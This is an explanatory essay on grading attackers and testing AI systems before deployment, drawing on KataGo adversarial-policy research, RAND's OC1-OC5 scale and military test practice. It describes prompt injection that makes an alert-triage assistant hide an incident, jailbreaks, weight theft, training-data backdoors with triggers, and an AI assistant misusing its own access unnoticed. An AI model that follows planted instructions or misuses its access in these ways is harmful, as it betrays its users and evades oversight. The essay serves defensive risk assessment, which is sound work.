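# How adversarial threat levels shape deployment decisions for AI systems

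## Why a deliberate attacker changes the decision

An adversarial threat level is an estimate of who is likely to attack a system, and with what skill and resources. A company trying out an AI tool among its own willing staff may face no attackers, while a product open to the public attracts hobbyists and criminals, and a tool inside a government ministry may interest foreign intelligence services. The deployer, who puts the system into use, has to decide how thoroughly to test and protect it, what to let it do, whom to give it to and how soon. A decision that is sensible in one of these settings can be reckless in another.

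An attacker, or adversary, is a person or group that deliberately tries to make an AI system fail, to misuse it or to steal it. A threat model is a written description of the attackers that security engineers expect, including what those attackers want, what they can do and what they can reach. It helps determine what counts as an attack. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026), in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, argue that a model's error becomes a successful attack only when an attacker has a feasible path, the threat model is stated, testers can observe the behaviour and the behaviour violates some purpose the system serves. For example, an assistant that accidentally drops a warning from a summary has a fault, but the same omission is an attack if a stranger planted a sentence to cause it, and the stranger can try again.

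### Failure by chance and failure by search

Ordinary users encounter a rare fault at random. If it appears in one conversation in a million and a service handles ten million conversations a month, about ten people a month will encounter it, and the deployer can weigh those cases against the good the service does. This calculation assumes that no user is trying to trigger the fault. An attacker looks for inputs that trigger it and repeats whatever works. The one-in-a-million rate is then at most a rough guide to how long a blind search would take, and attackers who learn from their failures don't search blindly. The rate can't be used to estimate how often the fault will occur once somebody has found it.

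A well-documented case comes from Go, a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. KataGo, a Go program that David Wu published in 2019, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs built solely to beat it. These programs used only ordinary moves, but the researchers had a frozen copy of KataGo and could see its response to any position, though not the numbers inside its network. Each program played many games against the copy and learned only from its own turns, starting with old, weak versions of KataGo before moving on to strong ones.

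Finding the first opponent took 0.13 percent of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo, playing without look-ahead, to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The researchers blocked the trick with a hand-written rule, and the opponent lost all of its next 1,000 games. They then searched for a new opponent against the repaired program, using about 14 percent of KataGo's training computation. The new opponent steers KataGo into building a ring-shaped group of stones, then encloses the ring and captures it. Although human amateurs beat this opponent, it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, and 72 percent of 50 games in which KataGo looked ahead so far that a single move would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

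In one such game, described move by move on the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 90 percent by move 9. The encirclement began at move 74, and until move 189 KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that someone who had played Go for a few months might find. Such rings are, according to the game notes, "normally very rare", which helps explain why the weakness had stayed hidden. Professionals and enthusiasts had practised against KataGo and analysed games with it for about three years, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their opponent, which created the ring in game after game.

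A person can do it too. Kellin Pelrine, an expert-level player on the team, studied the opponent's games and then, without computer help, beat a top KataGo bot on a public server in 14 of 15 games, according to *Human games*, another page of the website. He even won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played KataGo in Seoul with a two-stone head start. He lost the first game and won the next two, and The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) quotes him as unsure that he could do it consistently. Before the match, he had said that beating the program in an even game was "currently impossible", according to IBTimes Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. The versions of KataGo differ, so this is not a strict comparison. Still, Pelrine, the weaker player, could win after giving KataGo a head start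 because he was exploiting a known weakness, while Shin was trying to play good Go.

### How the defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's training started 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. This worked against the original opponent. A results page of *Adversarial policies in Go* shows that a network from May 2023 won 94.1 percent of 2,000 games against it without any look-ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against the new network, and the opponent's win rate climbed back to 47 percent with KataGo at a superhuman setting.

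Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences more systematically. The first was KataGo's own continuing practice on trap positions. The original opponent never beat the resulting network, but after further training that opponent won 92 percent of games, using 8 percent of the computation spent on the defence. The second defence alternated attack and repair for nine rounds. The final program lost only a few percent of games to the attacks it had practised against, but a new opponent, trained with less than 5 percent of the defence's computation, beat it 81 percent of the time at a moderate depth of look-ahead. Deeper look-ahead cut that opponent's win rate to 4 percent, though a different opponent still won 42 percent of games at a much deeper setting. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer,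 to test whether the old design was to blame. A retrained opponent won 78 percent of games against it, again with a ring.

Defending against any one fixed attack took little effort, but adaptive attacks broke every defence. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence and revises it after each failure. The defences did make attacks harder, and in the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as repairing the program. That added difficulty may stop an attacker with a small budget but will only delay one with a large budget, so a deployer needs some idea of which attackers to expect.

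It is debatable how far the Go results apply to other systems. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Both teams could also query a frozen target as often as they liked, whereas a company that runs an online service can limit queries, close accounts and change the model. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender, since players have few legal moves, programs face an opponent in every training game, and they are far stronger than people. An assistant that reads whatever strangers write to it must handle a much wider range of inputs. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that KataGo has since adopted a transformer network. The 2024 experiment used a different transformer, so it does not show how well KataGo's new network would resist attack. Circular groups are still among the weak points of Go programs discussed in Go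 Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an interview with KataGo's creator.

### Manipulation, misuse and theft

KataGo's opponents wanted only to make it lose. Attackers of a working AI system may want to manipulate its behaviour, misuse it against other people, or steal it, and these aims call for different defences.

Attackers who manipulate an AI system turn it against the people it serves. If the system's model reads text, they usually do this through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the model reads so that it follows them as if its user had given them. Allahbakhsh and colleagues describe an assistant that sorts security alerts. An attacker plants instructions in content that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst hears of it. The attacker does this without stealing a password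 or breaking into a server, by inducing the assistant to misuse its legitimate authority.

In misuse, the attacker is the user and the harm falls on somebody else. Deployers try to prevent misuse with safeguards, which include refusal training, filters, account checks and any other measure that stops people from using a model for harm. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should block. In *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a Microsoft guide for security reviews, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) observe that many attacks begin with legitimate access, and give the example of a business partner who uses a face-recognition service to produce deepfakes. The harm at stake depends on uplift, which is how much more the attacker achieves with the model than with other available means.

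A thief wants the model itself, which consists of its weights, the numbers it has learned. Anyone with a copy can run it without the developer's filters and account checks. Marshall and colleagues also list a slower route, in which the attacker sends the service a huge number of questions and trains a substitute on the answers. Theft also helps with the other two kinds of attack. The Go researchers could practise against a private copy for as long as they liked, and Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker might perfect a method on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

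A hypothetical assistant shows how these aims combine. It reads its user's email, finds documents in the files the user can open, and can send them to others. Its developer deploys the same model in a pilot among its own staff, in a public release, and at a foreign ministry.

| Setting | Who would manipulate it, and for what | Who would misuse it, and for what | Who would steal it, and for what |
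|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pilot | Few people yet; perhaps senders of mass fraud mail, for passwords and invoices | A disgruntled employee, to gather colleagues' documents | A rival company or a state service, for the model's abilities |
| Public release | Criminals, for bank details and private papers in users' mail | Fraudsters, to write and send convincing letters to their victims | The same rival or state service, and criminals who want a copy without safeguards |
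| Foreign ministry | Foreign intelligence services, for cables and negotiating positions | An official working for another state, to collect files quickly | A foreign service, for a copy on which to rehearse attacks on the ministry |

The likely attacker's capability varies along each row. In the public release, the people who try to misuse the assistant may be amateurs who spend an afternoon on it, those who send it hostile mail may be professional criminals, and the thief may be a state. In the ministry, the most capable attackers send the hostile mail, while only a few identified officials could misuse the assistant. The last column changes least, because all three settings use the same weights and a thief will go wherever a copy is easiest to take. Having friendly testers in the pilot therefore does not protect the weights. RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers into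 five grades. A deployer who assigns a single grade to a whole deployment will spend too much on protecting some parts of it and too little on others.

### What the deployer can adjust

Each of the deployer's choices affects some of these attackers more than others. The deployer can test only ordinary use, replay a list of known attacks, or add red-teaming, in which people or programs play the attacker with the owner's permission. The strongest red teams adapt as the Go researchers did. Securing the weights mainly protects against theft. The deployer also decides what the system may do without asking. The assistant might read every folder or only one, and might send documents itself or only draft the message. The deployer can limit use to its own staff, offer vetted access (release to identified and checked users before, or instead of, the public), or open the service to everyone. It can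 also publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model an open-weight model and leaves nothing to steal. Finally, it can delay release while repairs or better tests are under way.

Some of these choices can substitute for others, but not all of them can. A developer who cannot show that the assistant withstands prompt injection can remove its ability to send documents, so that a successful injection does less damage. Checking every user's identity helps against fraudsters with accounts, but not against a stranger who writes to those users, because the stranger doesn't need an account. Similarly, strong encryption of the weights will not stop the assistant from mailing a contract to the wrong person. The threat model shows which substitutions will work because it records how each attacker reaches the system.

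### Why a quiet pilot says little about public release

A pilot with cooperative testers shows how often the assistant finds the right document, how often it attaches the wrong one, and whether people want it at all. The failures in such a pilot happen by chance, and a few weeks of honest use will show how often the common ones occur.

The same weeks of staff testing are poor evidence about failures that someone has to search for, because the testers have no reason to hunt for them. Strangers can already write to the testers' inboxes, but few know that an assistant reads the mail, and attacking a small group of employees offers little reward. After public release, the reward grows with the number of users, anyone can open an account and practise, and one person who finds a working input can pass it on to thousands. KataGo was in open use for about three years, and its users included professionals.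 That trial was longer and more expert than most staff pilots will ever be, but it did not reveal a trap that beginners can avoid.

A deployer who wants to use the pilot to inform a decision about public release therefore has to include attackers in it. A red team can send hostile emails to the pilot's inboxes, watch how the assistant handles them, and try again with better wording. If the attacks fail, the strength of that evidence depends on the team's skill and how long it was allowed to keep trying. From a team that matches a patient fraudster in skill and persistence, the hypothetical developer would learn a good deal about the risks of public release, but much less about the risks at the foreign ministry, where the attackers may be professionals funded by a state.

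## Describing and grading the expected attacker

A deployer can begin by listing who would gain from manipulating, misusing or stealing the system, then record each attacker's skill, money, staff, time, equipment and access before assigning a grade. Grades based on a label such as "criminal" or "state" tend to be wrong, because the same organisation can attack in very different ways. An intelligence service may send a crude mass email, and an office worker with no technical training may be able to copy files that an outside gang could not reach in months.

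A fraudster might want bank details from people who use the public version of the email assistant. He works alone, writes convincing messages and knows a little about how language models behave. He has a few weeks, a laptop and some rented servers. He can't get into the developer's computers, but he can open an account and practise by sending hostile emails to himself. This access may help him more than his skill does, much as the frozen copy of KataGo helped the Go researchers. The deployer also has to estimate how much the fraudster would spend on this target. If he expects to make $5,000, he is unlikely to spend $10,000, while a foreign intelligence service may spend far more to get a document revealing a negotiating position than anyone would pay for it.

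### The OC1 to OC5 scale

The five attacker grades come from *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report on protecting advanced models from theft. Each grade describes an "operational capacity" (OC). *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definitions to attackers who target the techniques and design know-how that developers use to build models.

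| Grade | People | Time | Budget, up to | Starting position | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited professional expertise in security | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One person who is broadly capable in security | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
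| OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure without access, or an insider's access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading institutions | 100 people from several professions, including spies and burglars as well as hackers | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
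| OC5, top-priority operations | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states rank highest |

Each grade describes an operation, so one organisation can appear at several levels. A skilled group that sends the same malicious file to a million addresses is running an OC1 operation. The titles in the first column are only illustrations, and RAND uses the definition where the two conflict. Budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2, a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3, tenfold from OC3 to OC4 and a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5, so a deployer who misjudges an operation by one grade may be wrong about its budget by a factor of 100. The top cyber nations can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, whereas OC5 covers only a handful.

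RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and drew on their views to rate how feasible 38 attack methods are for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5. The ratings assume that the victim is an average technology company with basic security. The experts agreed much more about the three lower grades than about the two higher ones, so the ratings are least reliable for the attackers who can do the most damage. Eight of the methods were rated probably infeasible for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5, so protections against them are probably needed only against the strongest attackers. RAND also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each meant to withstand the attacker grade with the same number.

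Each rating describes a single operation, so a deployer who faces many attackers also has to account for their number. If each OC2 operation has a 1 percent chance of success and 200 take place independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. A public service may therefore face more risk from many OC2 attackers than from one OC3 gang, and the description of the expected attackers should include a rough count.

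The ratings also cover only theft. RAND left out prompt injection unless it makes a computer run the attacker's code, and did not examine misuse through ordinary accounts. Deployers grading attackers who manipulate or misuse a model can use the scale's figures for people, time and budget, but they have to determine themselves what such attackers can achieve.

### Two older scales

Engineers who protect factories and power systems have for years graded attackers under IEC 62443, a family of standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission. The standards describe four security levels that match protective measures to the strength of a potential adversary. According to *What are Cyber Security Levels (SLs)*, level 1 protects against "casual or coincidental violation", and level 2 protects against intentional attacks by people with simple means, few resources, generic skills and low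 motivation. Level 3 protects against sophisticated attacks by people with moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial control systems. Schneider Electric's product manual *IEC 62443 Standard* describes the attackers at level 4 as nation states with high motivation and multidisciplinary teams.

The IEC levels are also abbreviated SL, but their numbers don't correspond to the security levels for AI models. IEC level 1 covers honest mistakes, for which the OC scale has no grade, and level 4 covers every state attacker from OC4 to OC5. The IEC scheme also considers motivation, which the OC definitions leave out. Deployers have reason to record it because it determines how much of an attacker's capacity will go into one target. The published IEC descriptions give no budgets or headcounts, so two engineers could easily disagree about what "moderate resources" means.

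The IEC scheme also rates a protected zone on seven separate values instead of one, covering user identification, control of what users do, system integrity, confidentiality, restricted data flow, response to events and availability. A zone might score (3,3,3,1,2,1,3), which means strong protection in most respects but only level 1 for confidentiality and response to events. The ministry's assistant would need nearly the opposite balance, because a leaked cable does lasting harm, while a day without the assistant only means that officials search for documents themselves.

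Evaluators who use the Common Criteria (2022), a set of rules for evaluating the security of IT products, grade an attack by the "attack potential" it requires before they consider who might carry it out. ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023), a guide from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, lists six factors: elapsed time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access to samples, equipment, and the window of opportunity. Evaluators give each factor points and add them up. A higher total means that the attack requires a more capable attacker. The car industry uses a similar calculation.

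An example with invented points shows how the scores add up. A fraudster spends two months testing hostile emails on his own free account. An evaluator might give this attack 6 points for time, 2 for expertise and 1 for equipment, for a total of 9. It gets nothing for knowledge, samples or opportunity, because anyone can get an account at any hour. A specialist who has obtained the developer's confidential design documents finds a working email in three days, and scores 1 for time, 4 for expertise, 3 for knowledge and 1 for equipment, also totalling 9. The two attacks are equally hard on this scale, but limiting practice accounts would hinder only the fraudster, and protecting the documents better only the specialist. A deployer who keeps the individual scores can see which defence raises the total for each attack.

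Underestimating the attacker also narrows the evaluation. The Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) explains that evaluators need not test weaknesses that only an attacker above the stated potential could exploit. If the product's actual attackers are stronger, evaluators can follow the rules and still leave the relevant weaknesses untested.

### What AI developers write about attackers

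AI developers have been less systematic. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) collected every description of an attacker in the safety policies of twelve leading developers. These policies state which dangerous abilities a developer will test for and what it will do if a model has them. The survey covered cyberattacks and the making of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

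Magic, a company that develops AI coding tools, gives the most precise description of an attacker. Its policy describes a malicious person with the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate, who spends three months and $1 million on computing and has a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure. Amazon also describes skill by level of education, and its attacker understands offensive cyber operations at undergraduate level. Meta's "well-resourced group of high-skilled actors" and Microsoft's "well-resourced and expert actor" are much vaguer, and Zhang found no explanation of what those terms mean in practice. The policies of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker for either kind of misuse.

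Magic's attacker is precisely described but still hard to place on the OC scale. One person with undergraduate skills suggests OC1 or OC2, but the $1 million budget is the upper limit of OC3, which assumes ten experienced professionals. Most of that money goes on computing, which may substitute for the ten professionals. A single grade would therefore misstate either the attacker's budget or the number of people involved.

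Google DeepMind grades misusers and thieves separately in its policy, a distinction that most of the other policies leave unclear. It expects biological and chemical misuse to come mainly from people with low to medium resources, and thinks those people are unlikely to be able to steal a model as an OC3 group might.

Vague descriptions of attackers cause problems in testing. Zhang gives the example of how many attempts a tester should allow the model. One common measure counts a task as solved if any of 100 attempts succeeds, and another allows only five. A patient attacker with money can pay for 100 attempts and check them all, but someone in a hurry may stop after five. A policy that describes the attacker only as "low-skilled" gives the tester no basis for choosing, so two companies can seem to report on the same danger while measuring different things.

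Zhang's survey shows the policies as of 21 April 2026, and some of the wording may have changed since. Magic's policy dated from July 2024, while Anthropic's and Meta's were then less than three weeks old. Nearly all the detailed descriptions came from companies that don't release their model weights. Large open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax had mostly published nothing similar, although they can't withdraw a model after attackers have downloaded it.

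### Six attributes instead of one grade

To replace the loose labels, Zhang proposes that developers describe each attacker by six attributes and fix the description before testing starts. Five of the attributes have five tiers each, and the sixth, infrastructure, has four.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication, meaning skill with AI models | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Makes breakthroughs that experts thought impossible |
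| Prior domain knowledge, for instance of biology or hacking | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery and innovation |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a very small group doing everything | An institution of 100 or more that preserves its knowledge when people leave |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
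| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Two examples show what the longer description adds. In one, a radicalised graduate student in microbiology works alone with a university laboratory, several months and under $1,000. In the other, five criminals have up to $1 million and good technical skills, but little knowledge of their targets and only a few days to spare. Both could be called "moderately capable", but they require different tests. The student already knows the biology, so testers should find out whether the model helps an expert plan and organise a long project. The criminals know little about their targets, so testers should measure how much the model speeds up their research on a target.

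Two of the example grades also don't match the tier definitions. According to the written profile, the student has hardly used AI beyond ordinary consumer products, which fits the lowest tier of technical sophistication, but Zhang assigns the second tier, for people who run models on systems they control. The criminals rent their infrastructure but are in the tier for attackers who own theirs. If Zhang, who wrote the definitions, can misgrade an attacker by a tier, other graders are likely to disagree too, so a deployer would do well to have two people grade each attacker separately and discuss the differences.

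Access has no row of its own, so an insider's administrative rights count as infrastructure, in the same tier as a student's use of a university laboratory. A deployer should record access separately for theft and manipulation, where it can decide the outcome. Six entries still preserve information that a single grade discards, and they make it easy to see when one is missing. The OC grade remains useful as a summary, particularly for choosing how to protect the weights, which is the purpose RAND designed it for.

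### Comparing the grades with real attackers

Past attacks give some idea of whether the grades are realistic. To set the financial tiers, Zhang used Oftedal's analysis of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 dollars. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost roughly $900,000 in 2026 dollars, which is within the budget of OC3. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent about $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin, several times the limit for OC4, though it was not a state. Small budgets are typical, but the amount an attacker spends does not show how much harm it causes or what kind of organisation it is.

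The time attackers take varies just as much. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports each year on how long intruders stay in a victim's network before anyone notices. In its 2026 report, which Zhang uses to set the tiers for time, the median for 2025 was 14 days. About 42 percent of intrusions lasted no more than a week, and about 12 percent lasted longer than six months. Those figures leave out the weeks or months of preparation before the break-in. Records of terrorism in the United States do cover preparation. In the 272 cases with usable dates, one attack in five took ten days or less to plan, and 98 percent were over within three years.

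A short stay may mean that the intruder was an amateur, that the defenders were good, or that a professional needed only a few hours to copy what he wanted, so the 14-day median doesn't show that most attackers belong in the lower grades. The data also exclude undiscovered intrusions. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed believed that the public had never learned of the vast majority of well-funded state attacks they knew about. A deployer who grades attackers only from published incidents will therefore tend to underestimate the strongest ones. But this secrecy doesn't prove that a state is interested in a particular deployment, which depends on what the state would gain from it.

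RAND compiled some figures on state spending from press and official reports, and these help to check the upper grades. American intelligence agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, so more than 100 large operations a year is plausible for a leading power, although we don't know how many of the 231 were large. Estimates of North Korea's annual spending on cyber operations range from about $400 million to $800 million, which would pay for 40 to 80 operations at the limit of OC4 but not even one at the limit of OC5. However, states reuse their tools. Once an intelligence service has a secret way into a common web browser, using it against one more victim costs little, so pricing each attack separately makes states look weaker than they are.

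Higher-grade attackers can use cheap methods too. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker remote control of a device, and an OC1 attacker could buy five of them. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered it highly feasible for attackers at every grade from OC1 to OC5 to obtain secrets through people, for instance by bribing them or drawing them into conversation. One careless or unhappy employee can make up for a low-grade attacker's lack of resources.

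### Attackers who use AI

The OC definitions grade attackers by people, weeks and dollars, and AI tools change what an attacker can do with each. Zhang describes a March 2026 trial in which researchers from Scale AI, SecureBio, Oxford and Berkeley compared novices who had access to several leading models with novices who had only internet search. The group with the models was about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions. The UK AI Security Institute has found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them process more text, which costs money. An unskilled attacker can therefore buy some skill, and earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what an attacker with a model could do. Experts who examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for biological risks considered it helpful for the speed and breadth of research but not capable of truly new ideas.

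None of these studies measured whether an attacker moves up a whole OC grade. The step from OC1 to OC2 seems the easiest, because it takes mostly skill and a few weeks of work, which a model can partly replace. Between OC2 and OC3, a model might do the work of some of the ten professionals, but the attacker still needs infrastructure and a way in. OC4 attackers also have legal protection, intercepted communications and agents who can approach staff in person, and software can't supply those. It is reasonable to grade small attackers one step higher as a precaution if they can use capable AI tools, and to make no automatic adjustment for states.

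The deployer should not count the same help twice. Attackers can already use other companies' models and any open-weight model, so their starting grade should include that help. The deployer should then measure the new model's uplift from that starting point. The starting grade goes out of date as better tools reach the public, so each grade needs a date and a note of the tools it assumes.

A threat model can also list the AI system itself as a possible insider. An assistant that works with confidential documents has the access of an employee but works much faster, and a flaw in its training could lead it to misuse that access even with no outside attacker involved. The OC scale fits this case poorly, since a model has no budget of its own and its effort isn't usefully measured in weeks. The deployer can still record the same things it would for a human insider, including what the system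 can do, which files and accounts it can reach, and whether it could act without anyone noticing.

### Grading the assistant's attackers

For the invented assistant, the grades might look like this.

| Setting | Manipulation | Misuse | Theft of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff pilot | OC1, from mass fraud mail | OC3 as an insider, but one person with little skill | OC3 from a rival company, OC4 from a state |
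| Public release | OC2 from single fraudsters, OC3 from organised gangs | OC1 and OC2, in large numbers | OC3 and OC4, as in the pilot |
| Foreign ministry | OC4, or OC5 for a top-priority target | OC3 as an insider, perhaps with help from an OC4 service | OC4, as in the pilot |

An OC3 grade needs a note describing the attacker, as the pilot's first two grades show. The disgruntled employee is graded above the criminals who send fraud mail, though he may be less skilled than any of them. He is in OC3 only because that grade includes insiders, whose access makes up for their lack of resources. RAND acknowledges that OC3 is an especially mixed group, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a strong defence against insiders costs about as much as one against gangs, although some of the measures differ. In the pilot, the deployer would note that the attacker is one person with no budget,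 ordinary office skills and full access to shared folders. These details suggest limiting what the assistant may open for him, and expensive defences against a ten-person hacking team seem unnecessary for this attacker.

In the public release, the fraudster from the start of the section is an OC2 attacker on his own. If he can use a capable model to write and sort thousands of variants, the deployer might plan for OC3 skill without assuming OC3 infrastructure. The people who misuse the assistant to write fraudulent letters are individually weaker, but there may be thousands of them, so the deployer should expect some to find whatever an OC2 attacker could.

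For the ministry, the difficult choice is between OC4 and OC5, whose upper budget limits differ by $990 million. The developer can't observe which foreign intelligence services are interested, but the ministry's security staff may know whether the ministry has been a target before and how important its current negotiations are to other governments. An official who works for a foreign service has an insider's access and a state's money and training, so grading him only as an OC3 insider understates the threat. The deployer can list him twice, once for the access he already has and once for the service that directs him.

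## Setting the strength of the tests

Once a deployer has graded the expected attackers, it needs testers of similar strength. If the testers are much weaker, good results are only weak evidence that the system will withstand the attackers. A deployer that uses much stronger testers pays for effort the decision doesn't require and may reject a system that is good enough for its setting. The deployer can adjust the testers' skill, hours, number of attempts and knowledge of the system.

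### From friendly users to informed enemies

Tests can be ordered by how closely the tester imitates an attacker. In a cooperative trial, such as the staff pilot of the invented email assistant, people do their ordinary work and report what goes wrong. In a cooperative vulnerability assessment, security specialists look for weaknesses with help from the engineers who built the system. An expert red team pursues an attacker's goal, such as getting a contract out of a mailbox, and usually starts with the access that attacker would have. In an open bounty, the developer pays anyone who can break the system, so hundreds of strangers may try at once. The most hostile test is an adaptive attack by testers with full knowledge of the defence.

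Less hostile tests have some advantages over more hostile ones. Bounty hunters are numerous and inventive, but they often know less about the system than the specialists in a cooperative assessment, who can ask an engineer which part worries her most. Running the cheaper tests first also makes the expensive ones more productive, because the red team doesn't spend its first week finding faults any engineer could have pointed out.

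All of these tests need a stated goal and a count of how often the attack works. A language model can respond differently to the same input, so a single success or failure may be due to chance. Allahbakhsh and colleagues therefore want test reports to give the success rate or the conditions for reproducing the attack, along with the attacker's capability and the harm that followed.

### The American military's two stages

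The US military runs a cooperative cybersecurity test on a system before a hostile one. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which oversees the testing of military systems in realistic conditions, described this sequence in a 2014 memorandum. According to DOT&E (2014), the cooperative stage should give a full picture of the system's security and, where necessary, substitute for the reconnaissance that an attacker would carry out.

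The *Cyber Survivability Test and Evaluation Handbook* (2025), from the Navy's operational test force (OPTEVFOR), describes the Navy's current version of these tests. In the cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment, testers have full access to the system and work with its owners, operators and engineers. They look for weaknesses that could affect the system's mission and turn their findings into "storyboards", which are attack plans from the viewpoint of an insider, an outsider or someone close to the system. In the adversarial assessment, a red team carries out these attacks with realistic techniques, almost always in the environment where the system will operate. Observers record whether the system and its operators prevent the attack, limit the damage and recover.

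The cooperative stage saves testers time, which they have less of than an enemy does. A foreign intelligence service can spend a year learning how a ship's network is laid out, while a red team may have a few weeks on board. If the team started with no information and failed, nobody would know whether the defences had worked or the team had run out of time. The adversarial stage is still necessary because a weakness on an engineer's list may prove harmless when operators are alert, or far worse than it looked when combined with another weakness.

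OPTEVFOR's handbook does not allow "cyber table top" exercises to replace tests. Participants in these exercises talk through possible attacks without carrying them out, which can reveal design problems early. OPTEVFOR allows some laboratory testing but warns that this has tended to lengthen the adversarial stage, because testers had to confirm their findings again on the real system. Confirming that a developer has repaired the listed faults does not change a system's overall verdict from "not cyber survivable" to "cyber survivable". This seems sensible given KataGo's history, in which a repair that completely stopped one opponent did not stop the next.

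In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its previous size. The two-stage sequence remained in place after the cut. The Navy's October 2025 handbook still applies the Pentagon's February 2025 cyber guidebook, and programmes under DOT&E's oversight still have to send the office their final test plan 60 days before testing. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, has since added rules for testing during development. Its *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), in force since 25 February, calls for repeated rounds of testing and repair, using both cooperative and adversarial methods and testers who are independent of the developers. It adds that this work does not replace operational testing. A week later the department revised its *DoW Cyber Table Top Guide*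 (2026) to match. These documents don't show whether an office of 46 people can examine as many test plans as carefully as before.

### Matching the testers to the grade

RAND's figures for people and time are a starting point for choosing testers, and a deployer can match them at the lower grades. But no ordinary deployer will hire 100 testers for a year to match an OC4 operation. Five testers working for two months provide less than one person-year of effort. The deployer can partly make up the difference by giving the testers the design documents, source code and internal access that attackers would spend much of their year acquiring.

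| Attacker | Testers and time | Knowledge and access |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One tester for a few days, with an automated replay of published attacks | An ordinary account or email address |
| OC2 | One or two specialists for several weeks | An ordinary account, with enough attempts to learn from failures |
| OC3, outside gang | A team with mixed skills for two or three months | A general description of the defences |
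| OC3, insider | One tester for a few weeks | An employee's real permissions |
| OC4 | The best available team for several months | Full design documents, and a starting point inside the network |
| OC5 | The same team, studying what happens after a defence fails | Full knowledge, with one or more defences switched off |

These are suggestions, and giving testers extra knowledge only partly makes up for having less time than a real attacker. Design documents can't give them everything an attacker could learn from a bribed employee or years of intercepted messages. At OC5, a test can't imitate the attacker at all, so it is more useful to find out how far the damage from a breach would spread.

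The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) concedes that Air Force testers cannot check for every possible breach of a model. For example, an attacker can create a backdoor by corrupting the training data so that the model misbehaves only when it meets a particular trigger, and testers can't try every possible trigger. The report recommends that testers set off a simulated backdoor and check whether the system that monitors the model detects it. It also recommends that red teams and ordinary testers work closely together, so that testers can check for the attacks that red teams discover.

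For the staff pilot of the email assistant, the developer might replay known hostile emails and ask one tester to play the disgruntled employee, using that employee's real permissions. Before the public release, it would need to give a specialist several weeks to imitate the lone fraudster and have a larger team imitate a gang. An open bounty also makes sense for the public release, because strangers will attack the assistant anyway and the developer would rather they report flaws before anyone exploits them. The foreign ministry needs testers with security clearance and full knowledge of the design, working on a copy of its system filled with fake cables. The cooperative assessment would come first, so that the testers don't spend their limited time learning how the ministry files its documents.

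### How many attempts to allow

The calculation that gave the combined risk from 200 OC2 operations also applies to a single attacker who keeps trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, whatever happened on the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success and the attacker makes 300 attempts, all of them fail with probability 0.99^300, or about 5 percent, so the attacker has about a 95 percent chance of getting through at least once. A fraudster can send 300 emails in an afternoon, so a filter that stops 99 percent of hostile emails would probably let at least one through.

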